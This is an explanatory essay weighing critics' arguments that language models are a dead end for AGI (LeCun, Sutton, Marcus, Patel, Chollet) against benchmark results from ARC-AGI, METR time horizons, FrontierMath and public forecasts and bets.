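Yann LeCun advised anyone who wants to find the successor to language models to stop studying language models, according to the edited translation of his keynote at ECCV 2026, a computer-vision conference, in 雷峰网's *Yann LeCun 万字演讲*. Few critics go that far. Many say that LLMs lack a particular ability, but expect a system that has it to still include a language model.

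### Do small errors add up?

LeCun's best-known objection is that mistakes must accumulate because LLMs are autoregressive, meaning that each token they write depends on the ones before it. Suppose every token has a probability *e* of taking the answer off track, and that an answer never gets back on track. The probability that an answer of *n* tokens is correct is then

(1 − *e*)ⁿ

Yann LeCun argues that errors accumulate when a language model generates an answer one token at a time. If each token has an independent probability *e* of making the answer wrong, an answer of *n* tokens is correct with probability (1 − *e*)ⁿ. With *e* = 1% and *n* = 100, this is about 37%. Better training can lower *e*, but by this argument a long enough answer will still almost certainly go wrong. PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar* shows that he was still making the argument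 in September 2025.

Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, accepts the algebra but questions whether real errors are independent and impossible to repair. Sawtell-Rickson (2025), in *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?*, points out that LeCun himself has called independence a strong assumption. A reader commenting on *Contra LeCun on autoregressive LLMs are doomed* adds that a model reasoning step by step can reach a wrong answer, then detect and correct the mistake.

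A small change to the formula shows how much this matters. Suppose that a model that has gone off track has a probability *r* of recovering at each step. In the long run, departures and recoveries balance, so the probability *p* of being on track satisfies

*e* × *p* = *r* × (1 − *p*), which gives *p* = *r* / (*e* + *r*)

| Steps | On track if *e* = 1% and *r* = 0 | On track if *e* = 1% and *r* = 20% |
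|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 96% |
| 100 | 37% | 95% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 95% |

In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson and colleagues (2025) used a small language model to solve the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of discs between three pegs, one disc at a time, without placing a larger disc on a smaller one. With 20 discs, it takes at least 1,048,575 moves. The researchers asked several copies of the model for each move and accepted a move once it led by enough votes. The system made every move correctly. But the researchers had supplied the strategy and divided the work into single moves, so their result shows that people can control accumulating errors but doesn't show that a model can plan a million steps for itself.

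The Riemann proof also depended on correction. If each of its 17 million lines had a one-in-a-million chance of an irreparable error, the proof would have had about a one-in-24-million chance of being correct. Lean rejects invalid steps so that a model can replace them, but no such checker exists for a plan to reorganise a hospital. If the model catches an error only once in a thousand steps, so that *r* = 0.1%, the long-run probability of being on track falls to 9%. LeCun's argument therefore doesn't hold in general, but it describes a real danger in long jobs where mistakes are hard to notice.

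### What the proofs about error establish

In *Hallucination is Inevitable*, Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024) try to prove that language models must make mistakes. They imagine a list of models, *h*₁, *h*₂, *h*₃ and so on, and a list of questions, *s*₁, *s*₂, *s*₃ and so on. They then choose a correct answer to *s*₁ that differs from *h*₁'s answer, a correct answer to *s*₂ that differs from *h*₂'s, and continue down the lists. Every model therefore gets at least one question wrong, however its developers trained it. If they instead choose a correct answer to each question *s*ₙ that differs from the answers of all the models from *h*₁ to *h*ₙ, every model gets infinitely many questions wrong.

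The proof is sound, but it doesn't show how often a model will be wrong about things people want to know, because it constructs the questions and answers so that the models get them wrong. It also applies to any computer program that answers questions, including LeCun's proposed systems. If a computer could in principle simulate a human brain, the proof applies to people too, so it can't show that LLMs will fall short of human intelligence.

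In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) studied more ordinary mistakes. Some facts, such as the birthdays of obscure people, follow no pattern, so a model can't work them out from other facts. Their theorem implies that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a model that has had only next-token training will get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. This assumes that the model's probabilities roughly match how often it is right.

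They don't conclude that such errors are inevitable in a finished system, since a model can answer "I don't know". Most benchmarks discourage that answer by giving no points for it and taking none away for a wrong guess. Suppose instead that a correct answer earned one point and a wrong one lost three. A guess with probability *p* of being right would then earn, on average,

*p* − 3(1 − *p*) = 4*p* − 3

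This is positive only when *p* is above 75%, so a model trained on such scores would learn to decline to answer when it was less sure. Neither proof shows that LLMs are a dead end, since AGI should be able to tell when it is guessing but doesn't need to know every fact, such as everyone's birthday.

### How much does a child see?

LeCun also argues that text contains too little information. In the keynote he estimated that the public text on the internet comes to about 30 trillion tokens of two or three bytes each. He compared this with what a child's eyes send to the brain, at about 2 megabytes a second, in the first four years of life. The published transcript gives the child 60,000 waking hours, which is more than four years contain, but 16,000 hours fits his total:

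- Text: 30 trillion tokens × 2 bytes = 60 terabytes, or 90 at 3 bytes each
- Vision: 16,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 2 megabytes ≈ 115 terabytes

By this count, a four-year-old has received at least as much data through the eyes as the largest models receive from text.

But the number of bytes is a poor measure of how much there is to learn. A security camera pointed at a wall for four years would also send terabytes. *Highlights from Lex Fridman's interview of Yann LeCun*, a forum post, suggests that the information reaching a child is probably orders of magnitude below the raw figure, though the version of the comparison it discusses used a raw figure about ten times higher. Text is often much denser, since one sentence in a physics book can summarise years of observation. Children born blind receive none of the visual data, yet they learn to talk and reason. LeCun's comparison better supports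 the narrower claim that some knowledge, such as how hard to grip a wet glass, rarely gets into text. Developers now also train leading models on images, which weakens the argument further.

The comparison also fits poorly with another of LeCun's arguments, that a 17-year-old learns to drive with about 20 hours of practice, while carmakers with billions of hours of recordings still can't build a car that drives itself everywhere. If a young child's visual experience is so valuable, the teenager has had much more than 20 hours of training. LeCun would presumably agree, since he thinks watching the world builds the common sense that later makes learning quick.

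Language models need far more text than people. The BabyLM Challenge, a competition in training models on little text, allows 100 million words, about as many as a child hears by the age of 13. LeCun's figure of 20 trillion words for the internet is 200,000 times as many. In *Pre-training under Infinite Compute*, Kim and colleagues (2025) improved on standard training by repeating the text, using larger models, limiting memorisation, and combining several models. Their best estimate was that, with unlimited computation, these methods would match the standard result with about a fifth of the data. That gain would still leave a 40,000-fold difference, although a leading model also learns far more facts than any child.

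Once trained, LLMs can come much closer to humans in how quickly they learn something new. On ARC-AGI-3, GPT-6 Astra needed fewer moves than the typical human tester on most levels of games that were new to it. It is easier to learn the rules of a small game quickly than to learn a profession that way, but this result counts against the claim that LLMs always need huge numbers of examples to do something new.

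### LeCun's alternative

LeCun wants AI to learn a world model from video and other sensor data, but he thinks it is a mistake to train such a model to predict every pixel. If a camera films a room, nobody can tell from the current frame who will walk in next. A model that has to predict every pixel of a future frame must also deal with many details that are unpredictable and don't matter.

His alternative is a joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. *LeWorldModel* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026) describes a small example with 15 million parameters. An encoder turns a picture into a short list of numbers. A predictor takes that list and an action, such as moving an arm to the left, and predicts the list for the next picture. Training reduces the squared distance between the predicted list and the actual one. The encoder can leave out details that don't help, because the model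 never has to draw the next picture.

With this training alone, the encoder can make every prediction perfect by giving every picture the same list of numbers, but the lists are then useless. Researchers call this collapse. Maes and colleagues prevent it by adding a penalty when the lists, taken together, don't spread out in a bell-shaped cloud. Identical lists have no spread, so the penalty for them is large.

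To plan, the system encodes a picture of the present situation and one of the goal. It tests many sequences of actions in the predictor, keeps those that end closest to the goal and generates similar ones. Then it carries out the first few actions, observes the result and plans again.

LeCun's alternative has a version of the problem for which he criticises LLMs, because its prediction errors also accumulate, as Maes and colleagues acknowledge. It limits their effect by planning again, much as a coding agent runs its program, reads the error message and tries again.

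### What has LeCun's approach achieved?

The most promising real-world results come from V-JEPA 2, which Meta developed while LeCun worked there. Meta trained it on more than a million hours of video and then on about 62 hours of robot data. According to TuttoTech's *Meta, l'IA che prevede il mondo* (2026), it completed 65% to 80% of pick-and-place tasks with unfamiliar objects, although only in controlled laboratories. *From Generation to Simulation* (2026), a survey of world models, reports that the robot version took about 16 seconds to plan each action, while a comparable method that generated pixels took about four minutes.

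LeCun's company, AMI Labs, raised $1.03 billion in March 2026. By August it had produced theoretical papers but no public model or product, according to FutureSearch's *Forecasting AMI Labs, Yann LeCun's Bet Against LLMs*. The forecasting firm gave AMI a 15% chance of beating the leading LLMs on a recognised benchmark before 2028.

Researchers at AMI and several universities have since published a more substantial result, *H-JEPA* (Zhang, Terver and colleagues, 2026), which stacks several predictors, each of which predicts further ahead than the one below. In one test, a simulated four-legged robot had to navigate a maze. The top level tracked the robot's approximate position and dropped the exact position of its legs, which changes too fast to predict far ahead. It set an intermediate goal, and the lower levels computed how to reach it. The success rate rose from 18% with one level to 73%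 with three.

More levels didn't always help. In a block-pushing task, the three-level system did badly, probably because the recordings were too short to train it well. Zhang and colleagues also tested their method on videos of real robots, but they only compared its plans with recorded movements, so they didn't show that it could control a robot.

On 18 November, Randall Balestriero, LeCun and Kerda Varaku released a preprint, summarised in Infobae's *Más allá de ChatGPT* (2026), about a different weakness. Suppose an unseen current pushes a boat off course. The researchers prove that a world model trained only on what actually happened can't determine by itself where the boat would have ended up if it had steered differently in the same current, however much data the model has. Their method uses the observed outcome to estimate the effect of the current. In four physics simulators, it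 raised the share of variation that the predictions explained from 38–46% to 86–96%.

LeCun and Balestriero claimed on 29 October that a small model given good data forms a better picture of the world than an LLM 660 times its size (reported in Cadot, 2026, *Yann LeCun tient peut-être la preuve*). Even if they are right, such a picture is only one part of general intelligence, and the small model may not be able to write, program or prove theorems.

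Success in a simulated maze is only a first step, and these results are modest compared with what LLMs can do. But that gap is weak evidence about which approach will go further, because the neural networks of the 1980s also looked unimpressive before they overtook their rivals.

### Is the gap in robotics closing?

Building a robot that could do ordinary housework in any home would be a good test of both approaches. LeCun notes in his keynote that a ten-year-old can clear a table and load a dishwasher the first time they are asked, and that nobody can build a machine that does the same.

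The BEHAVIOR Challenge measured part of this gap in 2025 with 50 simulated household tasks. The winning team used a model from the company Physical Intelligence that had been developed from a smaller model trained on pictures and text. The best entry was therefore a descendant of language models, but it scored only 26%, even counting partial credit.

In November 2025 Physical Intelligence reported that training a robot on its own attempts, with some human corrections, more than doubled the rate at which it completed some of its hardest tasks, including making espresso. The gap in robotics is closing, but these results come from selected tasks and don't show that a robot can do the chores in an unfamiliar house.

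### Imitation and experience

Richard Sutton objects that LLMs learn from what people have said about the world rather than from the results of acting in it. In a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he said that the models imitate people and have no real goal. He doesn't count next-token prediction as a goal, because a correct prediction changes nothing in the world. An animal adjusts its behaviour when an action has a result it didn't expect, whereas an LLM's parameters stay the same even if it writes that it is surprised.

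Patel replied that imitation and experience can work together. A model trained on text can already make sensible attempts at a problem, and reinforcement learning can then improve it by rewarding the attempts that succeed. A program that began by producing random symbols would almost never write a valid proof, so it would have almost no successes to learn from.

Developers now do much of what Patel describes, so the models no longer learn only by imitation. But most reinforcement learning tasks are ones that developers chose and can score, and the learning stops when training ends. Sutton wants an agent that keeps learning from its own experience throughout its life, as an animal does.

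The history of Go gives his view some support. AlphaGo first learned from human games, but AlphaGo Zero trained without them and became stronger. Human examples can therefore help at first and turn out to be unnecessary later, at least where an agent can practise millions of times.

Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, made a more technical criticism of reinforcement learning when Patel interviewed him in October 2025. If a model writes thousands of tokens and is graded only on whether the final answer is right, training usually makes all of those tokens more likely or all of them less likely, so it also reinforces bad steps that came before a correct answer. A pass-or-fail grade contains at most one bit of information. A person would go back over the attempt and work out which parts had helped.

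### Beyond the training data

The psychologist Gary Marcus has argued since the 1990s that neural networks generalise well to cases like those in their training data but poorly beyond them. In an early experiment, he trained a small network to copy binary numbers, using only even numbers, which always end in 0 in binary. When he gave the network odd numbers, it failed to copy the final 1, although a person would have seen at once that the rule was to copy every digit.

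In *The Illusion of Thinking* (June 2025), Shojaee and colleagues at Apple tested reasoning models on puzzles, including the Tower of Hanoi. Accuracy collapsed as the puzzles got larger, and it didn't improve much even when the researchers supplied the method for solving them. Marcus cited the results as support for his position, arguing that a system that can't reliably carry out a simple method is a poor foundation for AGI.

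Alex Lawsen replied that the test itself caused some of the failures. A solution for 15 discs takes 32,767 moves, more than the models could fit in an answer, and some of the river-crossing puzzles had no solution. When he asked models for a program that would print the moves instead, they could write one. This doesn't explain every failure, but it shows the collapse wasn't good evidence of a permanent limit. The million-move solution by Meyerson and colleagues came five months later.

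The strongest version of Marcus's claim, that LLMs can't go beyond what they have seen, is hard to maintain after the Riemann proof and Astra's results on new games. The evidence still fits a weaker version, that models are much better at some kinds of new problem than others and that people often can't tell in advance where models will fail. To test this version, critics would have to say beforehand which kinds of new problem models will fail on.

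Belova, Kansal and colleagues (2026) argue in *An Alternative Trajectory for Generative AI* that LLMs reason deeply only in mathematics and programming, because people in those fields have already written down precise concepts and rules. They propose doing the same in other fields, for example with maps of how diseases, symptoms and drugs are related, and training small specialist models on them. This might work well in medicine, but somebody has to build and maintain the maps. The same kind of work held back expert systems and Cyc, although language models could now do some of it.

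### Learning on the job

In *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner* (2025), Patel argued that LLMs' lack of continual learning may matter more than any weakness in reasoning. He imagined teaching the saxophone by letting a child try once, then sending her away and writing notes for the next beginner. However good the notes became, no student could read them and play well on the first attempt. Employees become valuable by building up context, learning from failures and finding small improvements, whereas an LLM begins each new job with the same parameters.

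Karpathy also counts this among the main reasons he thinks useful agents will take about a decade to develop. He suggested that people may turn the day's experience into lasting knowledge during sleep, and that LLMs have no equivalent.

Developers can't simply keep training a model while people use it, because the parameter changes that store a new fact can damage older knowledge. In *Self-Adapting Language Models*, Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025) tried to make such updates more effective. Their model wrote its own notes on a passage, trained on them, and then answered questions without seeing the passage. It answered 47% correctly, compared with 33.5% after training on the passage itself. But as the model trained on more passages, it got worse at answering questions about the earlier ones.

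The other solution is to leave the parameters unchanged and keep useful information in the model's input. This works only if the model can learn well from that input. *CL-bench* (2026) tested ten models on tasks that required new knowledge from documents supplied with the question, such as the rules of an unfamiliar system. The best, GPT-5.1, solved 23.7% of the tasks. Newer models may do considerably better, and Astra scored much higher on ARC-AGI-3 when its harness preserved its earlier reasoning.

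Harnesses have therefore made this gap less of a problem, but these experiments don't show that anyone has closed it. Patel's saxophone example suggests that notes are most likely to fall short for skills, which are harder for a model to write down than facts.

### A dead end or a component?

The critics disagree about what to do with LLMs even when they agree about what the models lack.

| Critic | What is missing | Role left for language models |
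|---|---|---|
| LeCun | A world model learned from sensor data, and planning with it | Useful for language, but not the path to human-like intelligence |
| Sutton | Goals, and continual learning from experience | Probably a poor place to start |
| Marcus | Explicit symbols and rules | Neural networks could be one part of a hybrid system |
| Belova and colleagues | Precise concepts outside mathematics and programming | Small models as cooperating specialists |
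| Patel and Karpathy | Lasting learning from use | A base that developers can extend |
| Hassabis | One or two more breakthroughs | A key component, and possibly more |

LeCun repeated in September 2026 that LLMs are not a viable path to human-like intelligence, according to Alliancy's *les LLM ne mèneront pas vers une intelligence humaine*. Yet FutureSearch notes that AMI's chief executive, Alexandre LeBrun, describes world models as complementary to LLMs. A robot could use an LLM to understand a request and a world model to plan its movements. If AGI combined the two in this way, LeCun would be right that scaling LLMs was not enough, but LLMs would still be part of the solution.

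Hassabis left the role of LLMs open at Davos, but in December 2025 he had said that scaled-up versions of current systems would at minimum be a key component of AGI and might be the whole of it. This position is easier to defend than LeCun's because it doesn't require proving that LLMs can never acquire the missing abilities. It is also harder to test, because almost any future AGI will probably process language, and people could call that part a descendant of today's models even if most of the system's intelligence came from somewhere else.

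### Have language models delayed AGI?

An approach can also do harm by drawing people away from better ones. In June 2024 François Chollet told Patel that OpenAI had probably set back progress towards AGI by five to ten years, because its success had led the leading laboratories to stop publishing their best research and because LLMs had taken attention and money from everything else. Chollet has since come to expect AGI sooner, but his argument doesn't depend on his forecast.

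The usual reply to the worry that LLMs draw researchers away from other approaches is that they have made the whole field much bigger. Suppose a field has 1,000 researchers and half of them work on alternatives to LLMs. If it grows to 10,000 and only a tenth work on alternatives, their number has still doubled, from 500 to 1,000. Even so, the alternatives may lose the most capable people or be unable to afford enough computers. But AMI raised a billion dollars to pursue an alternative to LLMs, so some investors still fund such work.

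Secrecy has also been less complete than Chollet feared. OpenAI released its first reasoning model in September 2024 without explaining in detail how it had trained the model. Four months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek published a method that produced similar results. Other discoveries may have stayed secret for longer, but outsiders can't know how many.

The estimate of a five-to-ten-year delay is a guess, because nobody can rerun the years since 2022 without ChatGPT. The delay would be real if AGI needs an idea that a small group could have found without LLMs or today's enormous computers. This happened before with neural networks, which had few researchers in the 1970s. The method that revived them in the 1980s could have been tested on much smaller machines than those used when it later became famous.

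## How did tests and predictions made in advance turn out?

François Chollet published the first ARC-AGI test in 2019 and designed it so that stored knowledge would help little. He expected large language models to do badly on it, and for five years they did. This is one of the few cases where someone predicted a weakness of these models and supplied a way to measure it.

### Puzzles that nobody has seen before

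Each task in ARC-AGI-1 shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The same hidden rule turns the first grid of every pair into the second, and the solver has to apply that rule to a new grid. In one public task, the first grid is always 3 cells by 3 and the second is 9 by 9. The rule is to divide the large grid into nine blocks and copy the small grid into each block whose matching cell in the small grid is coloured. For example, if only the top-left and centre cells are coloured, the copies go in the top-left and centre blocks, and the rest stays black.

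People need about 30 seconds for a typical ARC-AGI 1 task. According to Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026), a task usually gives only two to six examples, and each task has a different rule, so memorising old answers doesn't help.

In *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), Chollet explained why he thought language models failed the ARC tests. ARC Prize, the foundation he co-founded to run the tests, published the explanation. In his view, a language model stores millions of small programs learned from human text. When given a prompt, it fetches the program that fits best and runs it, a process he called "memorize, fetch, apply". He thought this method could produce any level of skill at familiar tasks, but that a new puzzle requires combining known pieces into a new program.

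The early scores fitted this explanation. GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020 and GPT-4o scored only 5% in 2024, although developers had used far more computation by then. Programs that simply tried huge numbers of combinations of grid operations could score up to 50%, so computers could already solve many puzzles that these language models could not.

### What Chollet said after o3

In December 2024 OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 75.7% on the ARC-AGI test when it sampled six answers per task, at about $26 a task. With 1,024 answers per task it scored 87.5%, at about $4,560 a task. ARC Prize had paid people roughly $5 a task to solve them.

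Chollet called the result "a genuine breakthrough" and wrote that o3 could adapt to tasks it had not encountered before. He accepted that the model had overcome the limitation he considered fundamental, but he credited a new idea rather than scaling. He argued that no amount of extra computation would have produced these results with GPT-4. He guessed that o3 searched through many possible chains of reasoning while a second model rated how promising they were.

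This guess let him keep his view of ordinary language models, but it now looks unnecessary. A month later, DeepSeek published a method that trained a single model to write long chains of reasoning without a separate search. OpenAI had also trained o3 on 75% of the public training puzzles, and ARC Prize had not been able to test a version without that training.

In the same article, Chollet also expected o3 to score below 30% on the next version of the test, ARC-AGI-2, even with a lot of computation, while a smart person would score over 95% without training. He added that AGI will have arrived when nobody can devise tasks that are easy for ordinary people and hard for AI. In May 2025 the best language models, including o3, scored 3.0% on ARC-AGI-2, though OpenAI had changed o3 before releasing it. Chollet had been right about the second test, but that year he shortened his forecast for AGI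 from about ten years to about five.

### The second and third versions

ARC-AGI-2 has the same format as the first test but harder rules. People take about five minutes on a typical task. ARC-AGI-3 replaces the grids with small games that have no instructions. The player has to find out what the controls do, what the goal is and how to reach it.

| Date | Test | System | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
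| 2024 | ARC-AGI-1 | GPT-4o | 5% |
| December 2024 | ARC-AGI-1 | o3, early version | 75.7% to 87.5% |
| May 2025 | ARC-AGI-2 | Best language models | 3.0% |
| December 2025 | ARC-AGI-2 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 37.6% |
| July 2026 | ARC-AGI-2 | GPT-5.6 | 92.5% |
| March 2026 | ARC-AGI-3 | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.37% |
| July 2026 | ARC-AGI-3 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% |
| July 2026 | ARC-AGI-3 | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% |
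| September 2026 | ARC-AGI-3 | GPT-6 Astra, standard harness | 62.7% |
| September 2026 | ARC-AGI-3 | GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's settings | 99.9% |

Models came close to solving the first test after five years, the second after about sixteen months, and the third after less than six months. ARC Prize's *Results* shows that by November GPT-6.2 had reached 100% on ARC-AGI-3, and models from Google and Anthropic were above 97%. It doesn't list the harness used for these scores. Its figure for GPT-6 matches the one obtained with OpenAI's settings, so the other scores probably come from each developer's own settings too.

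Scores on ARC-AGI-3 are not percentages of games solved. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* gives the formula for each level:

level score = (human moves / AI moves)², up to a maximum of 1

If a person needs 10 moves and the model needs 20, the model gets 25% for that level. If it needs 100, it gets 1%. At launch, "human moves" meant the number taken by the second-best of ten first-time players. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester would score only 48% on the public games by this demanding standard. When ARC Prize reports that humans can solve 100% of the games, it means that people have solved every game, not that a typical person would get a perfect score.

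ARC Prize chose this formula because it expected people to remain more efficient than AI even after models could finish the games. The foundation reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that this expectation failed. With OpenAI's settings, Astra needed 51.7% fewer moves per level on average than the median player who completed the level. Leading models tend to struggle until they work out a game's rules, and then they play about as efficiently as people.

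### Which harness counts?

The gap between 62.7% and 99.9% comes from a dispute that began in July. OpenAI had been puzzled that GPT-5.6 Sol could solve open problems in mathematics but scored 7.8% on simple games. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes the low score to the official harness. After every move, the harness discarded the model's private reasoning, so the model had to work out the game again. Once the record of play passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest part.

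OpenAI changed both settings to keep the reasoning and to replace the record with a summary when the record got too long. Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI's customers already used these settings, and neither setting contained any information about the games.

Chollet largely accepted the argument. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that he ruled out harnesses built for the benchmark but allowed general settings that every customer can use. An earlier experiment shows why the distinction matters. With a harness hand-written for one game, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on that game and 0% on an unfamiliar one. Chollet admitted that using different settings for different companies creates a "potential parity issue", which he would tolerate if everybody reported settings and costs. The headline claim that Sol had beaten Opus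 5 was weaker, because Sol's 38.3% came from the public games and Opus 5's 30.2% from a set that ARC Prize keeps private.

Since September, ARC Prize has reported scores from two harnesses. The standard harness gives every model the same minimal interface, and the model keeps only the notes it chooses to write. The other uses the developer's own tools for managing memory. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scored 96.7% with these tools even with its reasoning effort set to none, far above its best result on the standard harness. The Next Web also acknowledges that its own launch coverage compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although the two scores came from different harnesses. On the same harness, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%, which is still a large increase for two months.

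Each score fairly measures a different ability. The 99.9% measures whether Astra can work out unfamiliar games, because the memory tools didn't tell it how to play. But a system that learns on the job has to decide for itself what to remember, and Astra's score fell by more than a third when it had to do that.

Despite Astra's 99.9% score, ARC Prize didn't call it AGI, because the games are closed worlds with fixed rules. The foundation is now considering tests of open-ended innovation and of AI that improves itself.

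### How long a job can a model finish?

ARC-AGI tasks take people minutes. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, tests them on longer tasks. It reports a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. A model with a two-hour horizon may take only ten minutes to complete a task that takes a person two hours.

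METR collected tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity and paid skilled people to do them. The time for a task is the average time of the people who succeeded, although METR had to estimate it for some tasks. Models then attempt the same tasks several times, and METR fits an S-shaped curve to each model's results. One way to write the curve is

P(success) = 1 / [1 + (*t* / *h*)^*s*]

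Here *t* is how long the task takes a human, *h* is the 50% horizon (the value of *t* at which the probability of success is one half), and *s* sets how steeply that probability falls as tasks get longer.

The 50% horizon can make a model look more dependable than it is. Suppose *h* is 12 hours and *s* is 1. The model then succeeds 80% of the time on tasks that take a person 3 hours, but 99% of the time only on tasks that take about 7 minutes. In practice, the gap between the 50% and 80% horizons can be wider. When METR first measured Claude Opus 4.5 in late 2025, the 50% horizon was 4 hours 49 minutes and the 80% horizon was 27 minutes. An employer who can't easily check the work should care more about the 80% horizon.

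| Model | Released | 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Tested March 2026 | At least 16 hours |

The first four values come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, published in January 2026 with a larger set of tasks. In March METR corrected its method, which lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%. The horizon grew about 200-fold in the 35 months from GPT-4 to Opus 4.6, doubling roughly every four and a half months.

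METR considers time-horizon estimates above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. An estimate depends mostly on tasks that a model sometimes passes and sometimes fails. Once a model passes nearly everything up to 16 hours, few such tasks remain, so one or two results can move the estimate by many hours. The uncertainty was already large for Opus 4.5, whose 95% confidence interval ran from under 2 hours to over 20. To measure a horizon of a month, somebody would have to pay skilled people to spend months on test tasks.

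Scores on Epoch AI's FrontierMath also rose close to the maximum. Tier 4, its hardest section, consists of research-level problems with answers that a computer can check. When Epoch launched it in July 2025 with 50 problems, the best model solved about 5%. In September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported 98%. Epoch corrected the benchmark in between, leaving 43 problems in Tier 4, so the percentages aren't exactly comparable, but errors in the problems can't explain such a large rise.

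### Predictions and bets

Tests often have no forecast attached, so it also helps to check people's predictions. The table includes a half-mocking forecast from July 2026, when Alberto wrote in *OpenAI GPT-5.6* that extending the line on the chart "the way the AI guys like to do" would put ARC-AGI-3 out of date by the end of the year.

| Date | Prediction | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| January 2022 | Yann LeCun: no model trained on text, not even a "GPT-5000", will learn that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table | Wrong within about a year |
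| January 2023 | The economist Bryan Caplan, in a bet: no AI will get As on five of six of his exams before 2029 | GPT-4 got an A that March on an exam where ChatGPT had got a D |
| November 2024 | The mathematician Terence Tao: the hardest FrontierMath problems will resist AI for several years at least | Models nearly solved a harder set in under two years |
| December 2024 | Chollet: ARC-AGI-2 could hold o3 below 30% | Right |
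| March 2025 | Dario Amodei: AI will be writing 90% of code in three to six months | Wrong for the software industry as a whole |
| Before March 2026 | ARC Prize: efficiency will keep separating people from AI | Wrong by September 2026 |
| July 2026 | Alberto: the trend would see ARC-AGI-3 solved by the end of 2026 | Right |

These are well-known predictions, not a random sample, so the number of wins on each side means little, and the kinds of mistakes are more informative. Sceptics did worst when they named a short task with a clear answer, while Amodei misjudged how fast a whole industry would change. In October 2025 he maintained that the 90% figure was already true at Anthropic and some of the companies it works with. He had not specified whose code he meant, so each side could claim to be right.

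Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, were more careful in a bet they made in December 2024. They listed ten tasks and agreed that a panel of judges would decide how many AI could do by the end of 2027. If the judges count eight or more, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity that Brundage chooses. Otherwise, Brundage gives $20,000 to a charity that Marcus chooses. The bet favors Brundage only if his chance of winning is above 10/11 (about 91%).

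The bet is still open. One task is to turn ordinary written proofs into a form that a computer can check, and the Lean version of the Riemann proof suggests that AI is close to doing this. Another is to learn the basics of almost any new video game within hours, and here the ARC-AGI-3 results favour Brundage. But three tasks require books worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, screenplays worthy of an Oscar and discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize, all with little or no human involvement. Brundage can miss only two of the ten tasks, so he needs at least one of these three. The Riemann proof is probably the closest AI has come to the required kind of discovery, but Levent Alpöge steered that work. Marcus looks more likely to win, even though AI has advanced faster since 2024 than many sceptics expected.

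The most detailed forecast on the optimistic side is *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. It describes AI systems taking over AI research within about two years. In early 2026 Kokotajlo and Lifland graded its predictions for 2025. They judged that most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule, but the measurable quantities had moved at about 65% of the forecast pace. For example, the forecast score for mid-2025 on a test of fixing bugs in real software was 85%, and the best models that summer scored about 75%.

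The forecasters found that progress had been slower than they predicted, even though people who grade their own forecasts may be lenient. The scenario predicted an AI that outperforms the best human programmers in March 2027, 23 months after publication. At 65% of the predicted pace, this would take about 35 months, moving the date to around March 2028. An error of a year matters a great deal to anyone planning for these systems, but it would give little support to someone who had expected the approach to stall.

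### Progress, or a poor stand-in?

People who accept these scores can still disagree about what they show. On the optimistic reading, models have gained an ability that AGI needs. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* argues that the games isolate novelty, ambiguity, planning and adaptation, which real tasks also demand. Astra's notes support this reading. In them, Astra invented its own shorthand for where objects were, how they affected one another and which moves to make next, so it seems to have worked out the rules of each game instead of stumbling on the answers.

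Sceptics argue that the tests measure general intelligence poorly and that developers have learned to pass them. Krakauer describes a feedback loop, absent from human intelligence testing, in which laboratories improve their models against benchmarks they already know. He also warns that because models have gone from being bad at everything to being good at everything, scores on different tests will rise together even if the tests measure no common ability.

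Passing ARC-AGI-1 is weak evidence of progress toward AGI, because an approach that leads nowhere near AGI has a good chance of passing it. Researchers at Cognizant trained a network with only 75 million parameters on ARC puzzles alone, and it solved about 76% of the public ARC-AGI-1 tasks. Training it and producing its answers took a little over four hours on one chip. The network can't do anything else, such as hold a conversation, and it scored only about 17% on ARC-AGI-2.

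If the optimistic reading is right, models that do well on the published games should do about as well on similar games they haven't seen. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* describes a test of this using Witness, Guanghan Ning's private set of puzzle games. Opus 5 was far ahead on ARC-AGI-3 but tied with two other models on Witness. It stated the hidden rules of one game before making a move, because the game used common mechanics. When a game combined rules in a less familiar way, Opus 5 did worse than its predecessor. Ning thinks these results are consistent with Opus 5 having been trained on similar games, though he can't tell what data Anthropic used.

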